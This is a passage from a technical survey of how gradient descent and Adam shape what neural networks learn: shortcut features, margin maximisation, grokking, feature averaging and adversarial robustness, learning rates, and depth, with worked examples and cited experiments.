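We can test this with the linear classifier by varying c, the strength of the common feature in the rare examples. As before, 90% of the examples have yx = (1, 0), but the other 10% now have yx = (c, 1). The common feature alone eventually makes the weight of a rare example fall roughly like 1/t^c. The next table shows the coefficient B of the rare feature.

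| c | Time until B reaches 1 | Late growth of B, exponential loss | Final value of B, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | log t | 1 |
| 0.5 | 92 | ½ log t | 0.5 |
| 1 | 15 million | log log t | 0 |
| 2 | never | stops at 0.096 | −1 |

For c below 1, the rare feature is delayed but ends up with a fixed share of the classifier's weight. At c = 1, its coefficient B still grows without limit, but so slowly that its share tends to zero. At c = 2, its total gradient over training is finite, so B never exceeds ⅓ log(4/3), or about 0.096. Consistent with this, the max-margin direction includes the rare feature only when c is below 1. Squared loss doesn't fix the problem, because it leaves the rare feature at zero for c = 1 and gives it the wrong sign for c = 2.

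Examples that contradict the shortcut have a negative c. In a linear classifier, they ensure that the shortcut only delays learning of the core feature. If a fraction p of the examples contradict the shortcut, the gradient on the core feature under the exponential loss is at least 2√(p(1 − p)) times what it would be without the shortcut at the same core coefficient. With p = 1%, learning the core feature therefore takes at most about five times as long.

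A network trained repeatedly on a fixed data set may also be able to fit the minority examples through their noise. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, each minority example can get a positive margin from its own noise, as mislabelled examples did in the high-dimensional data. The example then loses its extra weight even though the core feature has hardly grown.

The experiments do not show which case applies to real networks. The standard runs on the crescents lasted 10,000 steps, too few to distinguish a feature that grows like log log t from one that has stopped growing. Multiplicative growth also delays weaker features. In the diagonal network, the weaker feature appeared in every example and example weighting did not slow it relative to the stronger one, yet it would have reached a coefficient of 1 only at a margin of a million.

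## When early growth decides the final classifier

If a linear classifier trains long enough on separable data, its early phase has no effect on where it ends up. Soudry and colleagues proved that on the exponential or logistic loss, gradient descent from any starting point gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This vector points in the max-margin direction. For almost all data sets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the distance between the direction of w and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t. To halve that distance, training has to run for roughly the square of the time. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t.

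Networks of neurons also tend to a fixed direction, but which one they reach can depend on what happened while the neurons were small.

### How the smallest margins take over

Let c_i be the margin of example i under ŵ. After a long time, the example's margin under w is about c_i log t, so its weight is roughly t^(−c_i). The support vectors have c_i = 1 and weights of order 1/t. An example with c_i = 1.5 has a weight of order 1/t^1.5, and the ratio of its loss to a support vector's loss shrinks like 1/√t.

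The three examples from the earlier two-step calculation had yx = (2, 1) for A, (2, 0) for B and (−1, 2) for C. For these examples, ŵ is (0.5, 0.75), which gives margins of 1.75, 1 and 1, so B and C are the support vectors. Under gradient flow on the summed exponential loss, B's weight approaches 0.44/t and C's 0.38/t, while A's falls like 0.22/t^1.75. A's share of the total weight drops from a third at the start to about 0.8% at time 100 and 0.03% at time 10,000.

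The late gradient is therefore a positive combination of support vectors, and w ends up pointing along such a combination. For a linear classifier, only the max-margin direction satisfies this condition. In the example, even the remainder ρ(t) tends to the same vector, (0.41, 0.70), from every starting point.

### Stationary points of the margin problem

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its trainable weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. For a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained, the power is 2. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines two 2020 results on homogeneous networks, one by Lyu and Li and the other by Ji and Telgarsky. Suppose gradient flow on the logistic loss brings the average loss below (log 2)/n, which means the network classifies all n training examples correctly. Then the loss tends to zero,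 the norm of the weights grows without limit, and their direction converges.

The limit satisfies the first-order conditions of a margin problem, which is to minimise ‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example. At such a stationary point (or KKT point, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker),

θ = Σ_i λ_i ∇m_i(θ),

where the coefficients λ_i are nonnegative and only examples with the smallest margin can have a positive one. The reason is the same as in the linear case. Late in training only the smallest margins contribute to the gradient, and the weights can keep their direction only if the gradient points the same way.

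For a network, though, the vectors ∇m_i depend on θ, so the equation can have many solutions. The toy classifier from the first section, with weights u_1² and u_2² and the single example (1, 2), has two, ignoring signs. One is u = (0, 0.71), with squared norm 0.5, and the other is u = (1, 0), with squared norm 1. Both give a margin of 1, so the second is worse because its norm is larger. Gradient flow reaches it only if u_2 starts at exactly zero. In larger networks, training can reach suboptimal stationary points from ordinary random weights.

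Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extend the theory to networks that are only approximately homogeneous. Many activation functions break exact homogeneity, as do residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The extension uses the exponential loss and requires the deviation from homogeneity to grow more slowly than the output as the weights grow. It also requires a lower loss at the start, with a threshold that depends on the size of the deviation. Under these conditions, if the leading part of the network has degree M, the norm of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/M), and their direction converges to a stationary point of the margin problem for that leading part.

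All of these theorems begin after the network has fitted the data. They don't determine which stationary point training reaches.

### Symmetric data

Take the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) with label +1, and their opposites with label −1. Lyu and colleagues give a stationary point for a ReLU network with three neurons on these six points:

f(x) = max(0, (x_1 + x_2)/2) + max(0, (x_1 − x_2)/2) − max(0, −x_1).

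All six margins are 1, and the squared weights add up to 4.83. The linear classifier f(x) = x_1, which needs only two neurons, gives the same margins with squared weights that add up to 4. The margin divided by this sum is 0.25 for the linear classifier and 0.21 for the three-neuron network. The two can disagree away from the training data. At (−1, 4), for example, the three-neuron network predicts +1 and the linear classifier predicts −1.

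From a small initialisation, the neurons turn away from the three-neuron solution. Opposite inputs have the same yx, so every neuron has the same D, as in the earlier case of a linear target with Gaussian inputs. Here D is (0.5, 0), so positive neurons turn to (1, 0) and negative ones to (−1, 0). By the time the output is large enough to matter, no neuron points along (1, 1) or (1, −1).

Lyu and colleagues prove that on any linearly separable data set with this symmetry, a two-layer leaky ReLU network converges to the max-margin linear classifier. They train both layers by gradient flow on the logistic loss, starting from small Gaussian weights, but the theorem gives no explicit bound on how small the weights must be. Apart from technical conditions, the result excludes only the case where all m neurons settle on the same side, which has probability 2^(−(m−1)), or about 0.2% for ten neurons.

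No other classifier this network can represent has a larger margin relative to its weights. We can show this by replacing each neuron (a, w) with the pair (a, w) and (−a, −w), scaled down so that the total norm stays the same. The margin on x becomes the average of the old margins on x and −x, so the smallest margin can't fall. Each pair is also a linear function, because the kinks of its two neurons cancel.

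The neurons first align with the average of the yx vectors, which is usually not the max-margin direction. Late training then rotates them, so the early phase does not determine the final direction. The network still behaves like two neurons after alignment, however wide it is. The proof shows that late training always reaches the best margin for two neurons with opposite signs on opposite sides.

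In experiments, the agreement between trained networks and the max-margin linear classifier extended to data without exact symmetry. Lyu and colleagues trained networks of 100 neurons on random points in 50 dimensions, with an initialization 0.001 times the standard scale. With 10 training points, the networks' test error was 30.5%, compared with 30.2% for the linear classifier. With 30 points, the errors were 15.6% and 17.6%, respectively, and with 100 points both were 2.9%.

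### Three added points

Lyu and colleagues show that, for any linearly separable data set, adding three carefully placed points is enough to make training converge to a classifier with a linear boundary and a smaller margin than a bent boundary would allow. All three points have label +1. One lies far out along the max-margin direction, and the other two lie just on the positive side of the boundary, far apart from each other.

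For instance, start with (1, 0), labelled +1, and (−1, 0), labelled −1, and add (10, 0), (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). Let the leaky ReLU have slope 0.5 for negative inputs. A positive neuron along (1, 0) then has slope 1 on the four positive examples and 0.5 on the negative one. On the average exponential loss, its growth rate while the outputs are small is

(1 + 10 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 · 1)/5 = 2.34.

A negative neuron along (−1, 0) has slope 0.5 on the positive examples and 1 on the negative example, so its rate is only 1.32. Without the added points, the data are symmetric and both rates are 0.75.

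If both neurons start with norm 0.001, the negative neuron has norm 0.049 when the positive one reaches norm 1. If they start at 0.000001, the negative neuron has norm 0.0024 at that point. As the initial scale shrinks, the network behaves more like a single positive neuron.

Late training does not undo this. The points (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) end up with the smallest margins and nearly all the weight. The negative neurons have slope 0.5 on both, so they grow at half the relative rate of the positive neurons and fall further behind. The positive neurons can't specialize in different points either, because they share a direction and therefore have the same D.

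The boundary is the vertical axis, which passes within 0.1 of two training points. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, the smallest margin is 0.05. Two equal positive neurons pointing 60 degrees above and below the horizontal axis would raise the smallest margin to 0.125. Their boundary bends away from the two points and stays about 0.59 from them. Some neurons in a wide network start near those directions, but they all turn to the horizontal axis during alignment.

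In Boursier and Flammarion's regression example, the same loss of directions kept a wide network from fitting the data. Here the network classifies every training example correctly, and the only harm is a smaller margin.

The theorem assumes a balanced start with at least one positive neuron. The far point must be far enough out, the other two must be close enough to the boundary, and the initial scale must again be small enough. Lyu and colleagues also ran gradient descent on data of this kind, with an initial scale 0.001 times the standard one, and the trained network had a linear boundary, as predicted.

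### When a late bias overturns an early one

In these examples the neurons start small, and the loss does not penalise large weights. With large initial weights and a little weight decay, late training can instead replace the early classifier altogether. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves this for smooth homogeneous networks under gradient flow. The initial weights are a large number α times a fixed vector, which is chosen so that the initial output is zero. For classification, the objective is the exponential loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², with a small positive λ.

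At first the network trains lazily, and the result is the max-margin classifier of its linear approximation around the starting weights. Meanwhile weight decay shrinks the initial weights to about αe^(−λt) times the fixed vector. As long as this factor is large, the classifier stays the same. At about

t = (1/λ) log α

the factor reaches 1 and the lazy approximation breaks down. For α = 100 and λ = 0.001, that is at about time 4,600. Soon afterwards there are times at which the weights point close to a stationary point of the network's own margin problem. On a scale set by (1/λ) log α, the change is abrupt, and if only the later classifier does well on new inputs, the result is grokking, which also occurred on the high-dimensional XOR clusters.

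In a diagonal linear network where each coefficient is u_k² − v_k², the early classifier has the largest margin relative to the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. The late stationary point, if it is the global optimum, has the largest margin relative to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For the single example (1, 2), the direct version of the toy classifier reached the first of these directions and the squared version reached the second. The diagonal network moves from the first to the second during training.

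Whether the shift from the early classifier to the late one helps depends on the data. In one experiment with 256 training examples, the correct label depended on only 3 of 100,000 coordinates. The early classifier needs on the order of 300,000 examples for such a task, while the late one needs on the order of 100. The network fitted the training set quickly but failed on new inputs, and much later its test accuracy rose to 100%. In another experiment, the two classes had a wide gap between them, which suited the early classifier. Test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, which Lyu and colleagues call "misgrokking".

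They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of all pairs and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% only after 10 to 100 times as many steps. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network eventually generalised, but gradually.

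The early classifier disappears because weight decay erases the initial weights that support it. With small initial weights and no decay, nothing comparable erases the directions that neurons have taken during alignment.

### Nearly orthogonal data

On some data the early phase cannot affect the limit because there is only one stationary point to reach. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, prove this for a two-layer leaky ReLU network with fixed outgoing weights. The squared length of every input must be at least 3R²n/γ³ times the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, where n is the number of inputs, R is the ratio of the longest input's length to the shortest's, and γ is the smaller slope of the activation. With 100 standard Gaussian inputs and γ = 1/2, this requires roughly 100 million dimensions.

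At the stationary point, every training example has the same margin. All positive neurons are identical, as are all negative ones, so the first-layer matrix has rank at most 2. The decision boundary is linear, but it only approximately maximises the margin among linear classifiers. Once gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss has fitted the data, it converges to this solution regardless of which neurons grew first.

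The low rank can appear long before the limit. For a smoothed leaky ReLU and a small enough random initialization, Frei and colleagues show that one step of gradient descent reduces the stable rank to a constant, from a value that grows with the number of neurons or dimensions, whichever is smaller, and that it stays bounded afterwards. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) obtained a constant bound for ordinary ReLU networks on similar data.

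On CIFAR-10, where the images are far from orthogonal, the initial scale made a large difference. With the default initialisation, the stable rank of a network with 512 neurons never fell below 74. With a smaller initialisation, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. This resembles the theorem by Min and colleagues on neurons that align while small, although neither theorem covers these images.

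### Neurons that average several features

Low rank is a disadvantage when a class consists of several distinct groups. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study data with k equally common clusters in d dimensions in *Feature Averaging*. The cluster centres are orthogonal vectors of length √d, and each example is a centre plus standard Gaussian noise. Roughly half the clusters have label +1 and the rest have label −1. Each centre counts as a feature.

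Gradient descent makes every positive neuron point along the sum of all the positive cluster centres, and every negative neuron along the sum of the negative ones. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. A network could instead give each cluster its own neuron, with a threshold that keeps the neuron inactive on the other clusters.

Both networks classify almost every new input correctly, but they differ in how large a perturbation they can withstand. To fool the averaging network on a positive input, an attacker subtracts a little of every positive centre and adds a little of every negative one. Each of the k changes is small, but their effects add up in the network's two sums. If each class has k/2 clusters and we ignore the noise, a perturbation of length √(d/k) is enough to reach the decision boundary. With one neuron per cluster, the attacker has to go halfway to another centre,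 a distance of √(d/2). For d = 3,072, the two lengths are as follows.

| Clusters | Averaging network | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 39.2 |

The theorem covers a ReLU network with fixed outgoing weights, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. After about 1/η steps, where η is the step size, the incoming weights are close to the average and a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips nearly every prediction. This guarantee holds for a number of steps roughly exponential in √k. It requires tiny initial weights, a step size of at most order 1/d², at least order k^7 examples and at least order k^10 dimensions.

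Averaging starts with the first step. A neuron with random weights is active on some share of each cluster, and because the noise has the same length as the centres, that share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The first step therefore adds some of every positive centre to a positive neuron and subtracts some of every negative centre. The initial weights are so small that this step determines the neuron's direction, and the neuron is then active on all the positive training examples. From then on, each positive cluster pushes it nearly equally, because the example weights stay almost equal. The proof bounds these weights by adapting Chatterji and Long's loss-ratio argument.

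Longer training would probably not help. Li and colleagues cite two earlier papers, one by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir and the other by Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro, which show that on very similar data every stationary point of the margin problem is vulnerable to small perturbations. The norms of the weights may explain why. Suppose a network with both layers trained must give a margin of 1 to five orthogonal clusters of one class. Five separate neurons without thresholds need √5, or about 2.2, times the total squared weight of a single neuron pointing along the sum of the cluster centres. Maximising the margin relative to the weights therefore favours the single neuron, even though the five separate neurons would keep the inputs farther from the decision boundary.

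### Experiments with coarse and fine labels

Training on cluster labels instead of class labels changes the result. Li and colleagues train a network with k outputs, one per cluster, on the cross-entropy loss and then combine the outputs to predict the class. They prove that each neuron now aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant. The weights of the examples at the start of training already favour this alignment. With ten clusters and all outputs near zero, the network assigns each cluster a probability of 0.1. An example therefore pulls the output for its own cluster up with weight 0.9 and pushes each of the others down with weight 0.1, including those for other clusters in the same class.

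Fine labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network in which each neuron points along one cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in that cluster's class. The network predicts the cluster almost perfectly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) is still enough to make it misclassify. Gradient descent from small weights does not reach this network, so the benefit of fine labels also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent.

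The synthetic experiment used ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 examples, ten neurons and 100 steps, settings far outside the theorem's range. In networks trained on two classes, each neuron still learned an approximate average of the five cluster centres in its class. Its cosines with those centres were nearly equal, and its cosines with the other five were smaller. A perfect average would have a cosine of 0.45 with each of the five centres. With ten-class labels, each neuron aligned with one centre. Averaging persisted with 50,000 examples, with slightly correlated centres, and with centre lengths that varied between 0.6 and 1.4 times the original, but it required small initial weights and a small step size.

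To test this on photographs, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They replaced the last layer of a pretrained ResNet18, a standard image network, with a small ReLU network of 30 neurons. Treating the average representation of each class as a feature, they found the same two patterns. They also trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on this task and on telling odd from even digits in MNIST. As the attacks grew stronger, the networks trained on ten classes retained more accuracy than those trained on two. This agrees with the theory, but finer labels can change many other things in a deep network besides whether the last neurons average features.

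Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs, was a partial substitute on the synthetic data. It worked best with perturbations of length 40 and needed a wider network of 100 neurons. The neurons then partly separated the features, and robustness improved greatly but remained slightly lower than with ten-class labels.

Min and Vidal, who had conjectured in 2024 that ReLU networks average in this way, proposed a different remedy, replacing ReLU with a power of it. The early correlation function suggests how this works. For five orthogonal centres of one class, scaled to length 1, a neuron with activation max(0, z)^p has a correlation proportional to 1 if it points at a single centre, and to 5^(1 − p/2) if it points along their average. For ordinary ReLU, the correlation is 2.24 times as large along the average as at a single centre. The two are equal at p = 2, and at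 p = 3 the correlation along the average is only 0.45 times as large, so neurons that specialise have the advantage from the start. This remedy works with the original two-class labels, whereas finer labels require knowing the groups within each class.

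## How initialisation, step size, optimiser and depth change the result

Most of the theory so far describes a two-layer network that starts with tiny weights and follows gradient flow. In practice, networks usually have many layers, start with larger weights, and are trained in finite steps, often with an optimiser such as Adam. Some of these differences mainly affect the example weights, while others mainly affect how neurons turn and grow.

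### Larger starting weights

A common scheme, He initialisation, draws each weight with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. In a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 neurons and inputs whose coordinates have typical size 1, the starting outputs have a typical size of 1.4, and the margins of two examples typically differ by about 2. Under the exponential loss, one example therefore has about seven times the weight of the other from the first step. Under the logistic loss, margins of 1 and −1 give a ratio of 2.7. Because these differences come from the random starting function, the first update gives some examples more weight by chance. The default scheme for linear layers in the PyTorch library gives outputs of about 0.24, ignoring the constant terms, and an exponential weight ratio of about 1.4.

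Chizat and colleagues' mirrored pairs of neurons would make these example weights equal, but large neurons would still barely turn. In the He example with 100 input coordinates, a typical incoming vector has length 1.4 and a typical outgoing weight is 0.045. Raising the output on one example by 1 turns a typical active neuron by about 0.02 degrees.

The initial scale of balanced neurons limits how closely they can align with D early in training. Let s be the square root of the initial sum of ‖w_j‖² over all neurons. Suppose all neurons have the same norm and follow the earlier one-neuron calculation, where each starts at a right angle to D and its norm grows like cosh t. The neurons can produce an output of about 1 when cosh t = 1/s, and each neuron's remaining angle to D is then arcsin s.

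| Initial scale s | Time until the output is about 1 | Angle left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 14.5 | 0.00006° |
| 0.001 | 7.6 | 0.06° |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.7° |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 30° |
| 1 | 0 | 90° |

For small s, the time is close to log(2/s), so reducing s from one thousandth to one millionth only about doubles the time. At s = 1 there is no alignment phase. The earlier lower bound on the length of this phase, about log(1/(√h ε))/n for h neurons of norm ε, has the same logarithmic form. Min and colleagues prove a similar bound for networks with several classes.

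The product √h ε plays the role of s, so a wider network needs smaller neurons. Boursier and Flammarion therefore divide their scale λ by √m for m neurons, and note that the network would train lazily without this factor. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) classifies initialisations by how far the incoming weights move, relative to their starting size, as the width grows. This relative change tends to zero in the linear regime, stays finite in the critical regime and grows without limit in the condensed regime. In experiments, the active neurons in the condensed regime clustered around a few directions. A fixed λ with the 1/√m factor falls in the critical regime, and the scale must shrink faster with width to reach the condensed regime. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) reports a similar diagram for each layer of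 three-layer ReLU networks.

With common initialisations, the alignment phase described in the theorems is therefore short or absent. Networks can still learn features from these initialisations, but their neurons change direction while the outputs and example weights are already changing.

### What gradient flow leaves out

Gradient flow never raises the loss, and it slows down as it approaches a point where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent with finite steps can raise the loss and jump past such a point.

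Finite steps make little difference while neurons are small. One step multiplies the norm of an aligned, balanced neuron by 1 + ηρ, where ρ is the length of its D, whereas gradient flow would multiply it by e^(ηρ) in the same time. In the example with clusters of 70% and 30% and opposite labels, the slower neuron had norm 0.019 when the faster one reached 1. With a step size of 1, its norm at that point is 0.030, so even a step this large narrows the gap only slightly. *When Both Layers Learn* gives a bound on the number of alignment steps that is inversely proportional to both the step size and the length of the target's weight vector, so larger steps shorten alignment without removing it.

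Overshooting matters more once the network relies on a shortcut. Suppose a linear classifier has learned only a shortcut that is wrong on 2.5% of the examples. Under the logistic loss, gradient flow stops raising the shortcut's coefficient at its balance point, log 39, or about 3.7. A large step can raise the coefficient to 5. The examples the shortcut gets wrong then have 79% of the total weight, so the next step lowers the shortcut's coefficient. These examples also push the core feature's coefficient up.

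Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, propose that large step sizes (learning rates) make a deep network's outputs grow quickly, so it misclassifies minority examples with high confidence. If the network predicts from the shortcut and we multiply its outputs by k, the ratio of minority to majority loss grows like k e^(αk), where α is the majority margin before scaling. The ratio of example weights grows only like e^(αk), because a logistic weight can't exceed 1. With a minority margin of −5 and a majority margin of 5, the loss ratio is about 745 and the weight ratio about 148.

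The main experiments trained image networks at constant learning rates, without weight decay, until training accuracy reached 100%. The test sets broke the link between shortcut and label. Besides Colored MNIST, the experiments used Double MNIST, where the shortcut is a second, brighter digit. Both datasets have a 2.5% minority. A third dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, joins a digit, which is the shortcut, to a photograph that determines the label. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates.

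| Data | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, and the effect was much larger in the ResNets than in the fully connected networks. Across runs of ResNet18, test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that minority examples contributed at any time in training. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the runs also differed in other ways. Changing the momentum instead of the learning rate moved ResNet18's accuracy on Colored MNIST over nearly the same range, from 68.4% to 91.2%, and changing the batch size moved it from 68.4% to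 90.3%.

Barsbey and colleagues also followed individual neurons in two ResNet18 networks trained on Colored MNIST at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001. For each filter in the last convolutional layer, they measured how selectively it responded to one digit class and to one colour. They called a neuron class-dominant if it was more selective for the digit class and bias-dominant otherwise. At the higher learning rate, after about ten iterations, the great majority of class-dominant neurons stayed that way until the end of training, and at many of the measured times all of them did. Bias-dominant neurons did not persist in this way. Class-dominant neurons made up 55.4% of one final network and 85.9% of the other, so their prevalence alone does not explain a survival rate near 100%.

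In a fully connected network trained at a high learning rate, a neuron's reliance on colour grew and then dropped after a single large gradient update. Barsbey and colleagues presume that misclassified minority examples caused such updates, but did not isolate that cause.

The early steps seem to matter most. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the learning rate of a ResNet18 was lowered from 0.1 to 0.001 at different times. Networks that trained for 1,000 steps before the rate reached its lower value kept almost all the benefit of the high rate. The early phase therefore affected the final classifier here too, but through large steps rather than small initial weights.

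### How Adam changes the race

Adam is an optimiser that gives every weight its own step length. For each weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It then moves the weight by

η × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient).

If a weight's gradient is steady, the numerator and denominator of Adam's update have the same size, so the weight moves by about the step size η however small the gradient is. Adam's first step moves every weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An optimiser that does this at every step is called sign descent.

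Under sign descent, a neuron's growth rate no longer depends on the length of D or the neuron's current norm, the two quantities that determine which neurons grow fastest under gradient descent. Suppose the 70% and 30% clusters lie along different coordinate axes, and each has one aligned neuron with norm 0.001. With η = 0.001, both neurons reach norm 1 after 999 steps. Doubling one neuron's initial norm gets it there only one step sooner, whereas under gradient descent the advantage would last throughout training.

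With small batches, Adam removes only part of the difference in speed between common and rare features. If a feature appears in a fraction q of the examples and each step uses one example, its average gradient is proportional to q and its root-mean-square gradient is proportional to √q. Adam divides the first by the second, so it moves the feature's weight in proportion to √q. For features that appear in 70% and 30% of the examples, the speeds differ by a factor of 1.5, compared with 2.3 for gradient descent at the same neuron norms.

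Adam can also change a neuron's final direction. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies three Gaussian clusters in the plane. One has label −1 and lies on the negative side of the first axis. The other two have label +1 and lie on the positive side, one above the axis and one below it. The best boundary bends between the clusters. The network has ReLU neurons and fixed outgoing weights of 1 and −1, and the theorems assume unlimited data.

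Vasudeva and colleagues prove that under gradient flow all positive neurons end up along (1, 0) and all negative ones along (−1, 0), which gives a straight boundary. Under sign descent from a small initialisation, positive neurons end up 45 degrees above or below the axis, depending on which side they began, and the boundary bends. For example, with one choice of cluster positions used in the paper, a positive neuron 20 degrees above the axis has a gradient-descent update proportional to (0.110, 0.012). This update points only 6 degrees above the axis, so the neuron turns towards the axis. Sign descent gives both coordinates the same step, so its update points at 45 degrees.

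These theorems use a loss that is linear in the margin, so every example keeps the same weight throughout training. The difference between the two boundaries therefore comes entirely from the optimiser. The difference also depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the inputs changes the signs of the gradient's components.

With the logistic loss, 5,000 examples and 1,000 neurons, gradient descent again found a nearly straight boundary and Adam a bent one. The bend made little difference to test accuracy, which was 0.32 percentage points higher with Adam. The gaps were much larger when the training data contained a shortcut:

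- In a version of MNIST, a coloured patch separated images of 0 from images of 1 and 2. After the colours were swapped at test time, a two-layer network scored 66.6% if stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had trained it and 86% if Adam had. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, and the Adam network on 84%.
- In images that joined a digit to a photograph, the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%.
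- In a task with 50 binary inputs, the label depended on eight of them in a complicated way, and one other input agreed with it most of the time. At similar training loss, test accuracy was 89.6% for SGD and 97.9% for Adam.

The second result suggests that the SGD network had learned much of the core feature but hardly used it in its output. The choice of learning rate may explain part of these gaps, since Barsbey and colleagues shifted SGD's accuracy on Colored MNIST by more than 20 points by changing only the learning rate. Vasudeva and colleagues note that simpler features can be better when the test data resemble the training data.

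Adam also differs from gradient descent late in training. According to a cited result for linear classifiers on separable data, Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest coefficient in absolute value, instead of the Euclidean length of the weight vector. For the single example (1, 2) from the first section, Adam gives the direction (1, 1), whereas gradient descent gives (1, 2).

### Deeper networks wait longer and then grow faster

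Let L be the power with which a homogeneous network's output scales with its weights θ. For a ReLU network without constant terms, L is the number of trained layers. While the outputs are near zero, gradient flow on the exponential loss climbs the neural correlation function N(θ), as it does for L = 2. Write r for the norm of θ and u for its direction. The squared norm changes at the rate 2θ·∇N(θ), and Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions says that θ·∇N(θ) = L N(θ). Since N(θ) = r^L N(u), the norm obeys

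dr/dt = c r^(L−1), with c = L N(u).

For L = 2, this is exponential growth. For L above 2 and a constant, positive c, the solution is

r(t) = [r_0^(−(L−2)) − (L−2)ct]^(−1/(L−2)),

which becomes infinite at time 1/((L−2) c r_0^(L−2)). A real network leaves this curve earlier, because its outputs stop being small. The next table gives the time to reach norm 1 for c = 1.

| Initial norm | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
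|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

Depth also makes a head start matter much more. Suppose two parts of a network have the same c, but one starts at norm 0.002 and the other at 0.001. When the first reaches norm 1, the second is at 0.5 for L = 2 but only about 0.002 for L = 3. If both parts start at 0.001 and their values of c are 0.7 and 0.3, the slower one is at 0.019 for L = 2 and 0.0017 for L = 3 when the faster one reaches 1. To reach 1 at the same time, the slower part would need a start 52 times as large for L = 2, but only 2.3 times as large for L = 3. Initial size can therefore outweigh a feature's correlation with the labels much more easily in deeper networks.

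Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, prove that for L above 2, under gradient flow on the squared or logistic loss, the weights still settle in direction before they grow much. If the weights start at a small scale δ, they stay within a constant factor of δ up to a time of order 1/δ^(L−2). By the end of that time, as in their result for L = 2, the weights either point close to a critical direction of N or have shrunk close to zero. The proof divides the weights by δ and measures time in units of 1/δ^(L−2), so that nearly the same equation describes the early dynamics for every small δ.

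The theorem requires gradients without jumps, so it covers deep linear networks and networks with activations such as max(0, z)², but not deep ReLU networks. Kumar and Haupt trained a network of the second kind, with 20 neurons, two trained layers and L = 3, on 100 points in ten dimensions. After 50,360 steps the loss had barely changed, but one neuron had nearly all of the weight. We would expect this from the calculation, because small early differences between neurons grow so quickly when L = 3.

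They also looked for critical directions of N in three-layer networks by gradient ascent from random starts. For all 30 random data sets, with both ReLU and smoother activations, each hidden weight matrix was almost exactly rank one. So the low rank found in two-layer networks can appear in several layers at once, but there is no proof that training deep ReLU networks reaches such a point.

### Which predictions the ResNet measurements test

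The growth equation does not apply directly to a standard ResNet because batch normalisation rescales each channel to a fixed variance. Multiplying the convolutional weights before a batch normalisation layer by a positive constant leaves the layer's output unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant added to the variance. The gradient is then perpendicular to those weights, so gradient flow changes their direction but not their norm. A filter's norm in a ResNet is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the network uses its feature. The selectivity measurements by Barsbey and colleagues avoid this problem, but they test whether features persist, not whether the growth law holds.

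Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, measured how the optimiser distributes the training signal. They raised the average squared gradient in Adam's denominator to a power p instead of taking its square root. Setting p = 0 gives gradient descent with momentum, and p = 0.5 gives Adam.

One experiment compared small networks at equal training loss to separate the speed of training from its path. Some input features were usually present and informative, and others were rarely present and misleading. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 increased the ratio of rare-feature to common-feature update sizes from 0.07 to 0.38, while the upper tail of the test losses hardly changed. The larger ratio agrees with the calculation for rare features and shows a drawback of Adam's scaling, which amplifies rare features whether or not they are useful.

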